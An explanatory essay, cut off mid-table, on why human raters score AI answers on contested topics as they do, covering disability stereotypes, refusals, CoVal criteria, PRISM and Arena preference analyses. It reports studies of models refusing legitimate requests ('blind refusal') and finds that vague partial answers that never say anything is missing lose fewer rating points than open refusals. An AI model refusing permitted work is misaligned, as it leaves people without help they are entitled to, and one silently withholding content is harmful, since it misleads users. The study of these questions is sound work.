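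The prompt for that story came from *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), a study based on 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults. A moderator asked a chatbot for stories about disabled people working, travelling or seeing friends, and the participants then questioned it themselves. They rarely called its replies offensive or toxic, but they recognized stereotypes from their own lives and from the media, such as the able-bodied saviour and "inspiration porn", in which a disabled person's ordinary acts are used to inspire everyone else. In a pilot, people had labelled replies as stereotyped more often than as toxic or hateful, so the researchers added questions about stereotypes, misinformation and satisfaction with how the chatbot represented disability. A form with only the usual toxicity questions would have missed much of the dissatisfaction.

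Disabled people have made the same complaint about AI-generated images. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports that 25 disabled people in focus groups found that image generators repeatedly reduced disabilities to stereotypes.

Sympathetic answers can stereotype too. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) compares answers to people who mention being LGBTQIA+ with answers to people who mention being straight or say nothing about it. It found that some models wrote as if the LGBTQIA+ users had suffered rejection or were emotionally vulnerable, although nothing in the question suggested it. The practical advice changed less than the framing. The researchers coded the answers themselves, so the study identifies a fault that an LGBTQ rater could reasonably mark down, but it doesn't measure how often such raters would.

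The largest collection of raters' own reasons concerns images. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, asked 637 people to judge the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The prompts came from a dataset that people built to provoke harmful images. Each rater scored how harmful about 50 images were, chose reasons such as violence or stereotyping, and could add a comment. The raters wrote 5,372 comments.

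The instructions did not mention image quality, but raters considered it when judging safety. Some described disfigured faces and misplaced body parts as disturbing or as signs of harm. One rater thought a distorted face was "indicative of pain". Another, judging a different image, thought the man just had "a bit of a distorted face" and called the picture harmless. Raters also found images more harmful when they didn't match their prompts. A rater with no objection to the subject could therefore give an image a bad safety score because the model had drawn it badly.

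Melted faces occur in images, not text, so that effect doesn't carry over directly. The likely equivalents in text are clumsy phrases that a reader takes as contempt, and answers that miss the question and so seem evasive. The general lesson probably still applies. When a form covers only harm, a rater who notices a different fault has to report it as harm or leave it out.

The comments are better evidence of raters' reasons than of how common each reason was. Raters commented on only about 17 percent of the images they judged, and a third of raters never commented. At least a third of all comments came from 90 people who wrote more than 20 each.

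### Raters who know the subject well

Someone with personal knowledge of a subject may notice faults that other readers miss. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to score social media comments for toxicity and ableism on ten-point scales. Disabled raters scored ableist comments higher than non-disabled raters did, with averages of 7.07 and 6.01 for toxicity and 7.15 and 6.19 for ableism. The two groups' averages were almost the same for comments the researchers had classed as not ableist.

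A difference in general severity would have appeared in the ratings of both sets of comments. In the equation from the first section, the disabled raters seem to differ in the weight $w_{ik}$ they give to ableism, or in how readily they detect it, rather than in their leniency $a_i$. But people, not AI models, wrote these comments, and the raters scored harm rather than quality.

Phutane and colleagues also asked 40 other disabled people to assess four language models' explanations of what was ableist about such comments. One comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude replied that this assumed disabilities were "mutually exclusive or monolithic". A disabled participant explained that the comment was wrong because many legally blind people have some sight. Participants credited the models with recognizing common forms of ableism and being concise, but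 found the explanations generic, clinical and condescending, and one called an explanation "condemnation with no explanation".

These participants cared about the subject and agreed with the models that most of the comments were ableist, but they still wanted better answers. The study had no non-disabled group judging the explanations, so other readers might have found them just as cold.

Knowledge of a subject can also make a rater more lenient. Phutane and colleagues included a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism. Disabled raters gave it 1.33 for ableism because it was explaining the harm, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. In the image study, one prompt involved a racial slur against Black people. Every Black rater called the resulting image safe and every other rater called it unsafe.

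Members of a group don't always prefer work by other members. Smith and colleagues asked 110 disabled people, all with some training in disability or diversity issues, to mark the ableist passages in stories like Emily's, explain the problem and suggest a correction. The researchers combined their responses into one human version for each type of disability. More than 100 other disabled people then compared these with GPT-4o's versions. They agreed with both equally but preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and easier to read, though they also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human versions. Each human version combined several people's work, and the uneven style may have made some readers less likely to choose it. The result is still evidence against a general rule that people with a stake in a subject will mark AI output down.

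A stake in the subject doesn't explain every difference between groups, either. Women in the image study gave higher harm scores than men, and the difference was almost the same after Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. Removing images about race and nationality likewise had little effect on the comparison between White and non-White raters.

A religious reader might dislike an answer for what it leaves out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) scores answers to everyday ethical questions on whether they mention religion, and a passing reference to prayer or a rabbi earns full marks. A language model does the scoring, so the results don't show how religious people would rate the answers. A devout rater would probably expect more than a passing reference, but another believer might be content with sound secular advice.

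### Whether an AI model should take a side

Someone considering a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith might ask a chatbot for advice. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* quotes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro calling such a move "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". Human raters in the 2026 study read statements like this as strong encouragement. A Bahá'í might be delighted by this and still give the answer a 2 because they think a machine shouldn't nudge anyone towards or away from a religion.

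Six human raters scored 28 answers on how far the answers encouraged or discouraged a change of faith, and their agreement was 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The raters could have agreed that an answer was encouraging and still disagreed about whether a chatbot should encourage anyone.

The equation can represent this objection as a penalty *w* that a rater applies to any answer that takes a side, whichever side it is. If the same rater would give a balanced answer a score of *q*, then:

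- an answer on the rater's own side scores $q + b - w$;
- an answer on the opposing side scores $q - b - w$.

A rater whose *w* is larger than *b* prefers a balanced answer to one that agrees with them. A rater with a negative *w* wants the model to take a side.

In PARETO, *b* averaged 0.135. Balanced answers earned an extra 0.075, which is a rough estimate of *w*, though a preference for balance may not explain all of it. On average, then, agreement raised scores more than one-sidedness lowered them.

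An average can also hide people who strongly want neutrality and others who strongly reject it. PARETO can't identify which participants held either view because each participant read only one answer on an issue. None of its seven statements was about whether an AI model should take sides.

Some people do object to neutrality, as the PARETO comments about false balance show. A supporter of vaccination, for example, might mark down an answer that gives equal space to a claim the evidence has refuted. This complaint is harder to assess in a dispute about values, because raters disagree about whether giving both sides equal space is fair.

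### Scoring for other people

Suppose a teenager asks how contraception works and gets a frank, accurate reply. A rater who finds nothing wrong with the reply might still give it a 2, based on a guess that other parents would be upset.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two reactions by asking raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, every group's average rating was higher for the second question.

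| Raters | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

The raters' comments contain the same reasoning. One prompt asked for an image of red paint over a sleeping man, and the result looked like a man covered in blood. A rater who knew from the prompt that it was meant to be paint wrote that some people could still see it as violent.

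The raters may have overestimated other people's reactions. Each ethnic group expected others to give a harm score between 1.04 and 1.24, but the groups' own scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.09. Most groups guessed too high if "others" meant people like their fellow raters, but they may have been right if they were thinking of children or people with traumatic memories. The question didn't specify who "others" were, and Wang and colleagues suspect that different groups pictured different people.

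The image with the racial slur shows how such guesses can go wrong. The raters who called it unsafe may have been trying to protect Black people, but none of the Black participants in the study considered it unsafe. Those raters may instead have been applying their own rule against the word, and their scores aren't enough to tell which.

The distinction between people's own reactions and those they imagine in others should carry over from images to text, because people can worry about others in either medium. The size of the gap may differ, since an image can shock at a glance. Wang and colleagues asked about oneself and others in separate questions, and did not test which reaction raters report when a form simply asks how good an answer is. Their study therefore shows that people make this distinction, but not that concern for others lowers their quality ratings.

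### Refusals and evasions

A rater who considers a question legitimate has an obvious reason to give a refusal a low score. For example, a user might ask how to get around a plainly unjust rule, and the model declines because it doesn't help people evade rules. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes research on this behaviour, called "blind refusal", in which models decline whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd.

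*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways a model can respond to a sensitive request: refusing flatly, refusing with a reason, redirecting the user to a safer topic, answering partially or answering in full. The partial answers were deliberately vague and never said that anything was missing. The researchers recruited 480 Americans and gave them roles with harmless or malicious motives. For instance, a participant asking for classic jokes might play someone compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for material to offend people. Each participant rated eight responses on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and other reactions.

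Full answers scored best whatever the motive, and flat refusals scored worst. Partial answers reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with a reason and redirections came in between. On contested topics, a model that gives a partial answer without saying so might therefore lose fewer points than one that openly declines, even if neither tells the user what they wanted to know. Some raters may not notice what the partial answer leaves out.

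The type of response also influenced participants' views of what was ethically appropriate, even after Zheng and colleagues accounted for the motive. Raters' acceptance of a topic may therefore not come entirely from views they already held. Seeing a model answer a question may make the question seem more acceptable, and seeing it refuse may make the question seem less acceptable.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with correct and false answers. Its 599 American participants each read responses to 18 factual questions and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Depending on their group, they saw zero, two or four refusals. People preferred correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant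 information, raised the score to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.41 when there were four, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

Neither experiment directly tests contested topics. Nahar and colleagues left out politics and religion, and the refusals in their experiment cited a lack of information rather than an ethical objection. Zheng and colleagues covered offensive language, dangerous subjects, falsehoods and privacy, but their participants were playing roles.

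Votes by real users on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, show a similar pattern. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent of the time, while normal answers won 36 percent (Pasch, 2025, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*).

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to estimate how a refusal affects a conversation. Models produce answers partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case, focusing on prompts that a safety filter rated at least slightly risky. This comparison makes it unlikely that the topic explains the difference.

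In seven of the 13 model samples with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. There was no clear effect in the other six. The estimate for one of those six was positive, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the request. Sending another message is therefore an imperfect sign of satisfaction, and some people who continue would have given the refusal a very low score.

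### Opponents who give high scores

The reverse also happens. Owen, an invented rater from the first section, opposes adoption by same-sex couples but gave a 4 to an answer in favour of it. PARETO suggests that real raters do this too. Conservatives' average approval of answers arguing the liberal side was 0.47, just below the midpoint of 0.5. If none of them had approved, at least 88 percent would have had to choose the exact midpoint to produce that average, so it is far more likely that a fair number did approve.

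Some of the reasons that lower a supporter's score can raise an opponent's. An opponent may think an answer argues its case well, or that it would help the person who asked. OpenAI's contractors had to consider what would help the asker when they judged answers to other people's requests. Someone who objects to a topic may also reward a refusal. Ruth took two points off because the chatbot discussed how people form families. If it had refused, and she had found the refusal as clear as the original answer, she would have given it a 4 instead of a 2. An evaluator who read high scores as support for the topic would misread both Owen and Ruth.

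In the image study, several raters similarly condemned a prompt but not the picture it produced. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." They judged the result separately from the request, as a rater must do to give a good score to a well-made answer on an unwelcome subject. But the picture may have been harmless because it left out the objectionable part of the prompt, in which case these raters had less to overlook than Owen did.

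### Telling the reasons apart

Each reason predicts that a different change would raise the score.

| Reason for the low score | Comparison that would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poor treatment | Two answers with the same position, one better written | Focus groups and comments |
| Knowledge or a stake | The same AI answer, scored by people inside and outside the group | Group comparison for social media comments; mostly participants' remarks for AI output |
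| Objection to taking a side or staying neutral | A one-sided and a balanced answer, scored by the same rater | Comments; PARETO's averages fit but don't identify individuals |
| Concern for others | Separate scores for oneself and others, alongside a quality rating | Paired harm scores for images, and comments |
| Refusal or evasion | The same question, answered and refused | Randomized experiments, mostly away from contested topics |

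The evidence is strongest for refusals, because researchers controlled what the model did. For poor treatment and objections to taking sides, the evidence is mainly what people wrote or said. Those explanations may be sincere but incomplete, as the favourable comments in PARETO were. A supporter who calls an answer preachy could be reacting to something else, such as its length.

A study can show that a supporter marked an answer down for one of these reasons only if it also establishes that the rater supports the topic. PARETO recorded people's positions but did not vary how well an answer argued a given side. The image and disability studies mainly compared demographic groups, and a person who is disabled or Black does not necessarily hold a particular view about an answer's subject.

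A rater may mark down one answer for several reasons. If a model declines to discuss abortion and adds a lecture on respecting all viewpoints, a supporter may resent the refusal, the lecture or both. Nahar and colleagues' unexplained refusals consisted only of a sentence saying that the AI was unable to answer, and they still scored about 1.2 out of 5. At least for factual questions, a refusal alone is enough to bring the score close to the minimum. Measuring the lecture's added effect would require comparing two refusals of the same question that differ only in tone.

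## The unstated criteria raters apply, and how they are found

A rater who supports abortion rights may give a 2 to an answer in favour of them because it cites no evidence, although the instructions never asked for any. The score doesn't show the reason. A standard that affects the rating but appears in neither the instructions nor the score is a *hidden criterion*. In the equation from the first section, it is a feature $x_{jk}$ to which the rater gives a weight $w_{ik}$ without recording it. Some hidden criteria concern how other people might react. Instructions can fix some criteria in advance, but raters who receive no guidelines, such as those in PRISM, have to rely on their own.

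Researchers can find raters' unstated criteria by asking them what they want from an answer. They can also collect many of the raters' choices and calculate which features of the answers predict those choices.

### Asking raters what they want

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the first version dates from 2024, and the document contains both background values and explicit rules. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the criteria that these people had rated and written.

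Each participant worked through between 5 and 20 prompts, in four steps:

1. They read a prompt from an imaginary user, such as a question about whether universal basic income would help the American economy, and four possible answers. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how best to respond, and added one from GPT-4o.
2. They ranked the four answers and explained their choices.
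3. They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. A positive rating meant that an answer should do this, a negative one that it should avoid it, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared.
4. If they wished, they wrote criteria of their own and rated those too.

OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same four answers using the Model Spec, which the participants did not review. The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so the overall figure probably overstates agreement on contested topics.

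The 80 percent is also an imperfect measure of agreement with the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the feedback into general rules. A reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement and proposed changes to the Model Spec, and a researcher did the same after reading the responses. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it notes that they judged each behaviour in isolation, for instance ranking erotic answers without considering children's safety. A person may apply a criterion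 to one answer without wanting it as a rule for all answers.

### Contradictory criteria for the same prompt

One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. One positively rated criterion was to cover only those advantages and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Another was to add the Islamic context, and a third was to point out "patriarchal power dynamics" and possible drawbacks for women.

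No answer can meet all of these criteria. A participant who wanted only the economics could mark an answer down for discussing women's position, while another could mark it down for leaving it out. Neither score would show what that participant thought of polygyny.

Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria in two versions. CoVal-full contains all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged criteria that repeated one another and kept up to four highly rated, compatible ones. The core criteria for the polygyny prompt are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. They omit the request to stick to economics, so an answer with a perfect core score could still disappoint the people who made that request.

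A criterion can also make agreement with one side of an issue part of quality. In another prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs were. The core list for this prompt includes a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. It also includes affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. Meeting both criteria is hard, and a parent who disagrees with that affirmation would probably count it against the answer.

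Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion also takes judgement. GPT-5-Chat's reply to the parent left a blank for the family's belief and did not describe the relationships as equally legitimate, but it still received the point for affirming them.

### Turning criteria into a score

The CoVal-full score starts with the mean rating of each criterion that an answer meets. It multiplies each mean by the fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion, adds up the results and divides by the highest achievable total. If $m_k$ is the mean rating of criterion *k* and $n_k$ is its number of raters, the score is

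$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{met}} m_k \, n_k^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

Suppose a prompt has these three criteria:

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Takes one side | −4 | 16 | −4 × 2 = −8 |
| Explains the history | +5 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

An answer that cites evidence, explains the history and doesn't take a side earns the highest possible total, 17, so it scores 17/17 = 1. An answer that cites evidence but takes a side scores (12 − 8)/17 = 4/17, or about 0.24.

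Because of the fourth root, a criterion with 16 raters counts only twice as much as one with a single rater and the same mean. Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so each written criterion has only one rater, its author. Ready-made criteria therefore tend to count for more, even if many people would have endorsed a written one. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made list may also have steered participants' thinking towards the criteria on it.

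Duplicate criteria partly offset the lower weight of written criteria. Several of the criteria for universal basic income reward, in different words, evidence from places that have tried it. Each adds to the CoVal-full score separately, so an answer that cites such evidence can earn credit for it several times.

Using the mean creates a bigger problem on contested topics. If eight people rate "takes one side" at +8 and another eight rate it at −8, the mean is 0, so the score omits the criterion the raters disagree on most. The individual ratings in the dataset still record the disagreement.

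CoVal-core uses a simpler score, which is the share of its criteria that the answer meets. It has four criteria for the parent's prompt. GPT-5-Chat's answer met two of them, and GPT-5-Thinking's met all four.

### How well the criteria predict choices

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people. They used 140 of the prompts, with three answers to each. The first was the answer the original participants had ranked highest. A language model had rewritten the second to meet more of the criteria and the third to be generally clearer and more helpful.

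When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figure was similar for new and returning participants. Large differences in score predicted preferences more reliably than small ones, which predicted little.

The CoVal scores matched participants' combined ranking better than their individual rankings. The researchers averaged each answer's rank across participants to get one ordering per prompt, and the scores put about 75 percent of answer pairs in the same order. Averaging removes much of the variation between people. An evaluator could therefore use the criteria to predict which answer a group will favour, but they are a weak guide to any one rater's choice.

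In the original study, the corresponding figures were only 61 percent for CoVal-full and 58 percent for CoVal-core, even though participants had written their criteria after reading those answers. The two studies used different answers, so the results aren't directly comparable. The second study's result was probably better partly because one of its three answers was written to satisfy the criteria.

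### Inferring criteria from scores and votes

Researchers can infer raters' criteria without asking raters to state them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used two separate groups of raters. One group scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. The other marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, each answer contained, such as a factual mistake, irrelevant material or the refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score when the others stayed the same.

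Refusals lowered the score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting information in the request did. The raters had not said they cared more about getting an answer than a correct one, but their scores were consistent with that preference. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the result doesn't show how the same raters would weigh refusals and errors on a contested topic.

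Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed about 5,200 votes from Arena. They drew up a list of 29 properties, including politeness, length, harmlessness and freedom from severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers in each pair on nearly all of them. The researchers then estimated the probability that a voter chose answer A as

$$P(A) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{29} \alpha_i \varphi_i\right)$$

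Here $\varphi_i$ is +1 if answer A is better on property *i*, −1 if answer B is better and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the property's weight. If the answers differ only on property *i* and A is better on it, A's chance of winning is $\sigma(\alpha_i)$.

Human voters had, on average, a 63 percent chance of preferring an answer free of severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo, choosing between the same answers, had a 76 percent chance. Minor errors made almost no difference to human voters, but they clearly disliked answers in which the model admitted its limits.

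In 388 of the study's cases, the user's prompt expressed a subjective view. Among these, supporting that view increased an answer's chance of winning more than any other property did. The person who writes a prompt on Arena also casts the vote, so an opinion in the prompt is a good clue to the voter's position on the issue. Supporting the user's view is therefore close to what the equation calls stance agreement, and the result fits PARETO.

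### Finding criteria without a list

A fixed list of properties can only reveal criteria that researchers have already thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a method that finds the properties automatically, which they described in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

First, a program called an embedding model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's gives a list that represents how the two answers differ, though a person can't tell from the numbers what the difference is.

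The second step makes the difference readable with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a limited set of parts:

$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j d_j$$

The lists for the two answers are $e_A$ and $e_B$. Each $d_j$ is one recurring way in which answers differ, called a feature, and $z_j$ is how strongly this pair differs in that way. "Sparse" means most of the $z_j$ are zero. On average, four of the 32 features are active for any pair, so the network has to learn differences that recur across the dataset. Suppose answer A discusses abortion, answer B declines to, and both are plain paragraphs. A feature for engaging with the question would have a large positive value, and one for bulleted lists would be zero.

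In the third step, a language model names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what distinguishes the answers. A second model then reads the description and 300 other pairs, and picks the answer in each pair that fits the description better. The researchers discarded any description that did not reliably match the feature's values.

Only the fourth step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, the researchers estimated

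$$P(A) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers. Including length prevents a feature from looking important only because it is common in long answers. The weight $\beta_j$ shows whether raters tended to choose answers with the feature, and the researchers converted it into a change in the percentage of comparisons won.

The first three steps show which criteria a dataset could reveal. If every answer about abortion in a dataset is balanced, the ratings can't show whether raters want balance. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with another dataset, Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model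 that the researchers had told to express diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment. A study of one dataset could therefore miss a criterion that is obvious in the other, even if the same people rated both.

### What PRISM scores and Arena votes reward

The table gives some of the results. Each number is the change in an answer's win rate, in percentage points, when the answer has the feature and length stays the same.

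| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Informative, several sentences long, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 |
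| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |

PRISM's raters tended to reject both answers that asserted a definitive opinion and answers that declined to give an opinion. Movva and colleagues conclude that the raters wanted a response with the right amount of balance. But the average results could also combine raters who wanted the model to take a side with raters who objected when it did. The answers without an opinion may also have lost because of something else in them, such as a stock phrase about being an AI.

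Chen and colleagues examined the same ratings and found that raters were more tolerant of refusals on controversial topics. Overall, an increase of one standard deviation in refusal or disclaimer language was associated with a score 2.1 points lower on the 100-point scale. The penalty was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics. Some raters may consider disclaimers more appropriate in those conversations, or may simply expect them.

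On Arena, refusing the request had the largest effect of any feature. Earlier research had shown that refusals on ethical grounds rarely win there, and Movva and colleagues looked at the answers that beat these refusals. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one model had typically declined a request for sexual or otherwise harmful material and the other had supplied it. Voters nearly always chose the answer that supplied it.

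Dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain these votes. The researchers removed every pair in which either model explicitly refused, and answers that avoided sexual descriptions still lost more often. Some voters evidently wanted the sexual content itself. An evaluator who used their votes to measure general quality would partly be measuring how readily a model produces such content.

The same feature can have the opposite effect in another dataset. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of ratings for training helpful and harmless assistants, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower. Jokes helped an answer on Arena and hurt it in PRISM. These datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible. A criterion inferred from one group of raters may therefore not hold for another.

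### Whether people know their own reasons

Asking raters for their criteria works only if they know why they preferred an answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people who compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one and explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants missed 91 percent of these 200 swaps.

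Many participants justified a choice they hadn't made. One had chosen an answer that referred to the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer for "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Other explanations drew on the answer the person had actually chosen, so some people remembered their reasons even if they did not report the swap.

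The experiment made swaps hard to notice, because participants could no longer see the two answers side by side and had no particular stake in the subject. Wu reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps in earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes. Raters on contested topics may therefore report which side they are on more reliably than why they preferred one paragraph to another.

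CoVal's participants rated and wrote criteria after they had ranked the answers, so the criteria may have been justifications for those rankings rather than the reasons for them. Someone who ranked an answer first because they agreed with it could then have sincerely asked for clarity and evidence. Similarly, satisfied readers in PARETO praised the clarity of answers on their own side. But CoVal's criteria also modestly predicted what new people thought of new answers, so they can't all have been excuses for earlier rankings.

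PRISM allows a different test, because its participants stated their priorities before they rated anything. Chen and colleagues first measured qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalized words as a rough sign of factual content. On this measure, people who said a quality was important to them rewarded it by an average of only 0.09 rating points more than others did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

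The researchers then measured the same qualities through other participants' impressions of each model. This time, people gave higher ratings, by an average of 0.93 points, to models that were strong on the qualities they had said they valued. Their stated priorities were therefore real, but they concerned perceived qualities, which a count of words or numbers may miss.

Those perceptions can depend on things raters don't mention. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Length was also the feature most strongly associated with ratings, which were 5.6 points higher per standard deviation of length, although the survey had never asked about it. A rater may sincerely say they want several viewpoints on immigration and still judge a long answer to be more balanced than it is.

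Participants' specific comments predicted how much weight they gave to length, but their general priorities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. An evaluator who wants to know about a concrete feature will probably learn more by asking about it directly.

Even when raters are asked about each criterion directly, their judgement of one can affect their judgement of another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but didn't change its facts, and raters were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the facts. On a contested topic, a rater's dislike of an answer's conclusion could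 similarly affect their judgement of its accuracy.

### Whether an inferred feature is a criterion

Inferring criteria from choices avoids the problem of unreliable explanations, but the results are correlations, which don't establish why raters chose an answer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that the raters were probably marking them down for irrelevance. When someone asked what to wear to a formal event, for example, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. Many of the raters may have supported the environmental cause, since 75 percent of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

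The raters' own explanations offer a partial check. For 5,000 choices in Community Alignment, a language model compared what the rater had written with the features that were active for that pair. At least one feature matched in 60 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for randomly picked inactive features, so the method does find things that raters mention. However, a match only meant that the rater mentioned the same subject, whether or not they liked it, and the explanations themselves may be rationalizations.

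On contested topics, the most serious difficulty is that raters' apparent preference for a feature of an answer can reflect their agreement with its stance. In PARETO, each side liked answers on its own side best, but average approval was higher for balanced answers than for one-sided ones. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly infer that participants disliked answers that took a side.

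PRISM found that its raters disliked definitive opinions, but it did not record the raters' own positions on contested issues. They may have objected to the model having an opinion at all, or to the particular opinion it had. This is less of a problem in the Arena study by Li and colleagues when the prompt revealed the voter's view.

Deliberately varying a feature of answers gives stronger evidence that it affects ratings than only observing it. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, then compared raters' error counts with their own careful checks. Raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated closely with overall quality scores, at 0.68. A confident tone may well lead raters to trust a claim about gun control or immigration, though few would name it as a reason.

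Even this experiment changed more than the tone. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter. The researchers excluded refusals from their main comparison of error counts, but the difference in length remained, and shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

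## How instructions and expectations change what is measured

Raters who receive no guidelines apply their own criteria. If a company writes down what it wants and has raters check for it, the scores instead measure how well answers meet the company's criteria. Small changes in wording can also change what is measured, as the difference between "fair" and "approve" in PARETO showed.

### One answer under two kinds of instruction

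*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters. Raters give their own judgement under *descriptive* instructions. Under *prescriptive* instructions, they apply someone else's rule, even if they disagree with it.

Suppose the four invented raters from the first section score the chatbot's answer in favour of adoption by same-sex couples again. If their instructions are to score how good they personally find it, Marta and Ruth again give it a 2, and Owen and Deniz a 4. If the instructions instead require an answer to a disputed moral question to give each side's main arguments without recommending a position, and assign a 1 to any answer that doesn't, all four raters should give it a 1. If the rule is instead to give a 5 to any answer that replies directly to the question, all four should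 give it a 5.

A prescriptive instruction is meant to give every rater the same weights $w_{ik}$ in the equation and to reduce the pull of agreement $b_i$ to zero. If this works, the scores show whether the answer followed the rule, and they are no longer affected by Deniz's pleasure at the conclusion or Ruth's objection to the topic.

Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind of instruction better in general. Descriptive instructions suit a researcher who wants to know what different people believe, or a developer who wants to know how acceptable an answer would be to users. Prescriptive instructions suit a social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. When raters are applying a rule, disagreement means that somebody misapplied it or that the rule is unclear, but when they are giving their own views, it may reflect a real difference of opinion or a careless mistake,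 and the labels alone don't show which.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 74% | 0.20 |
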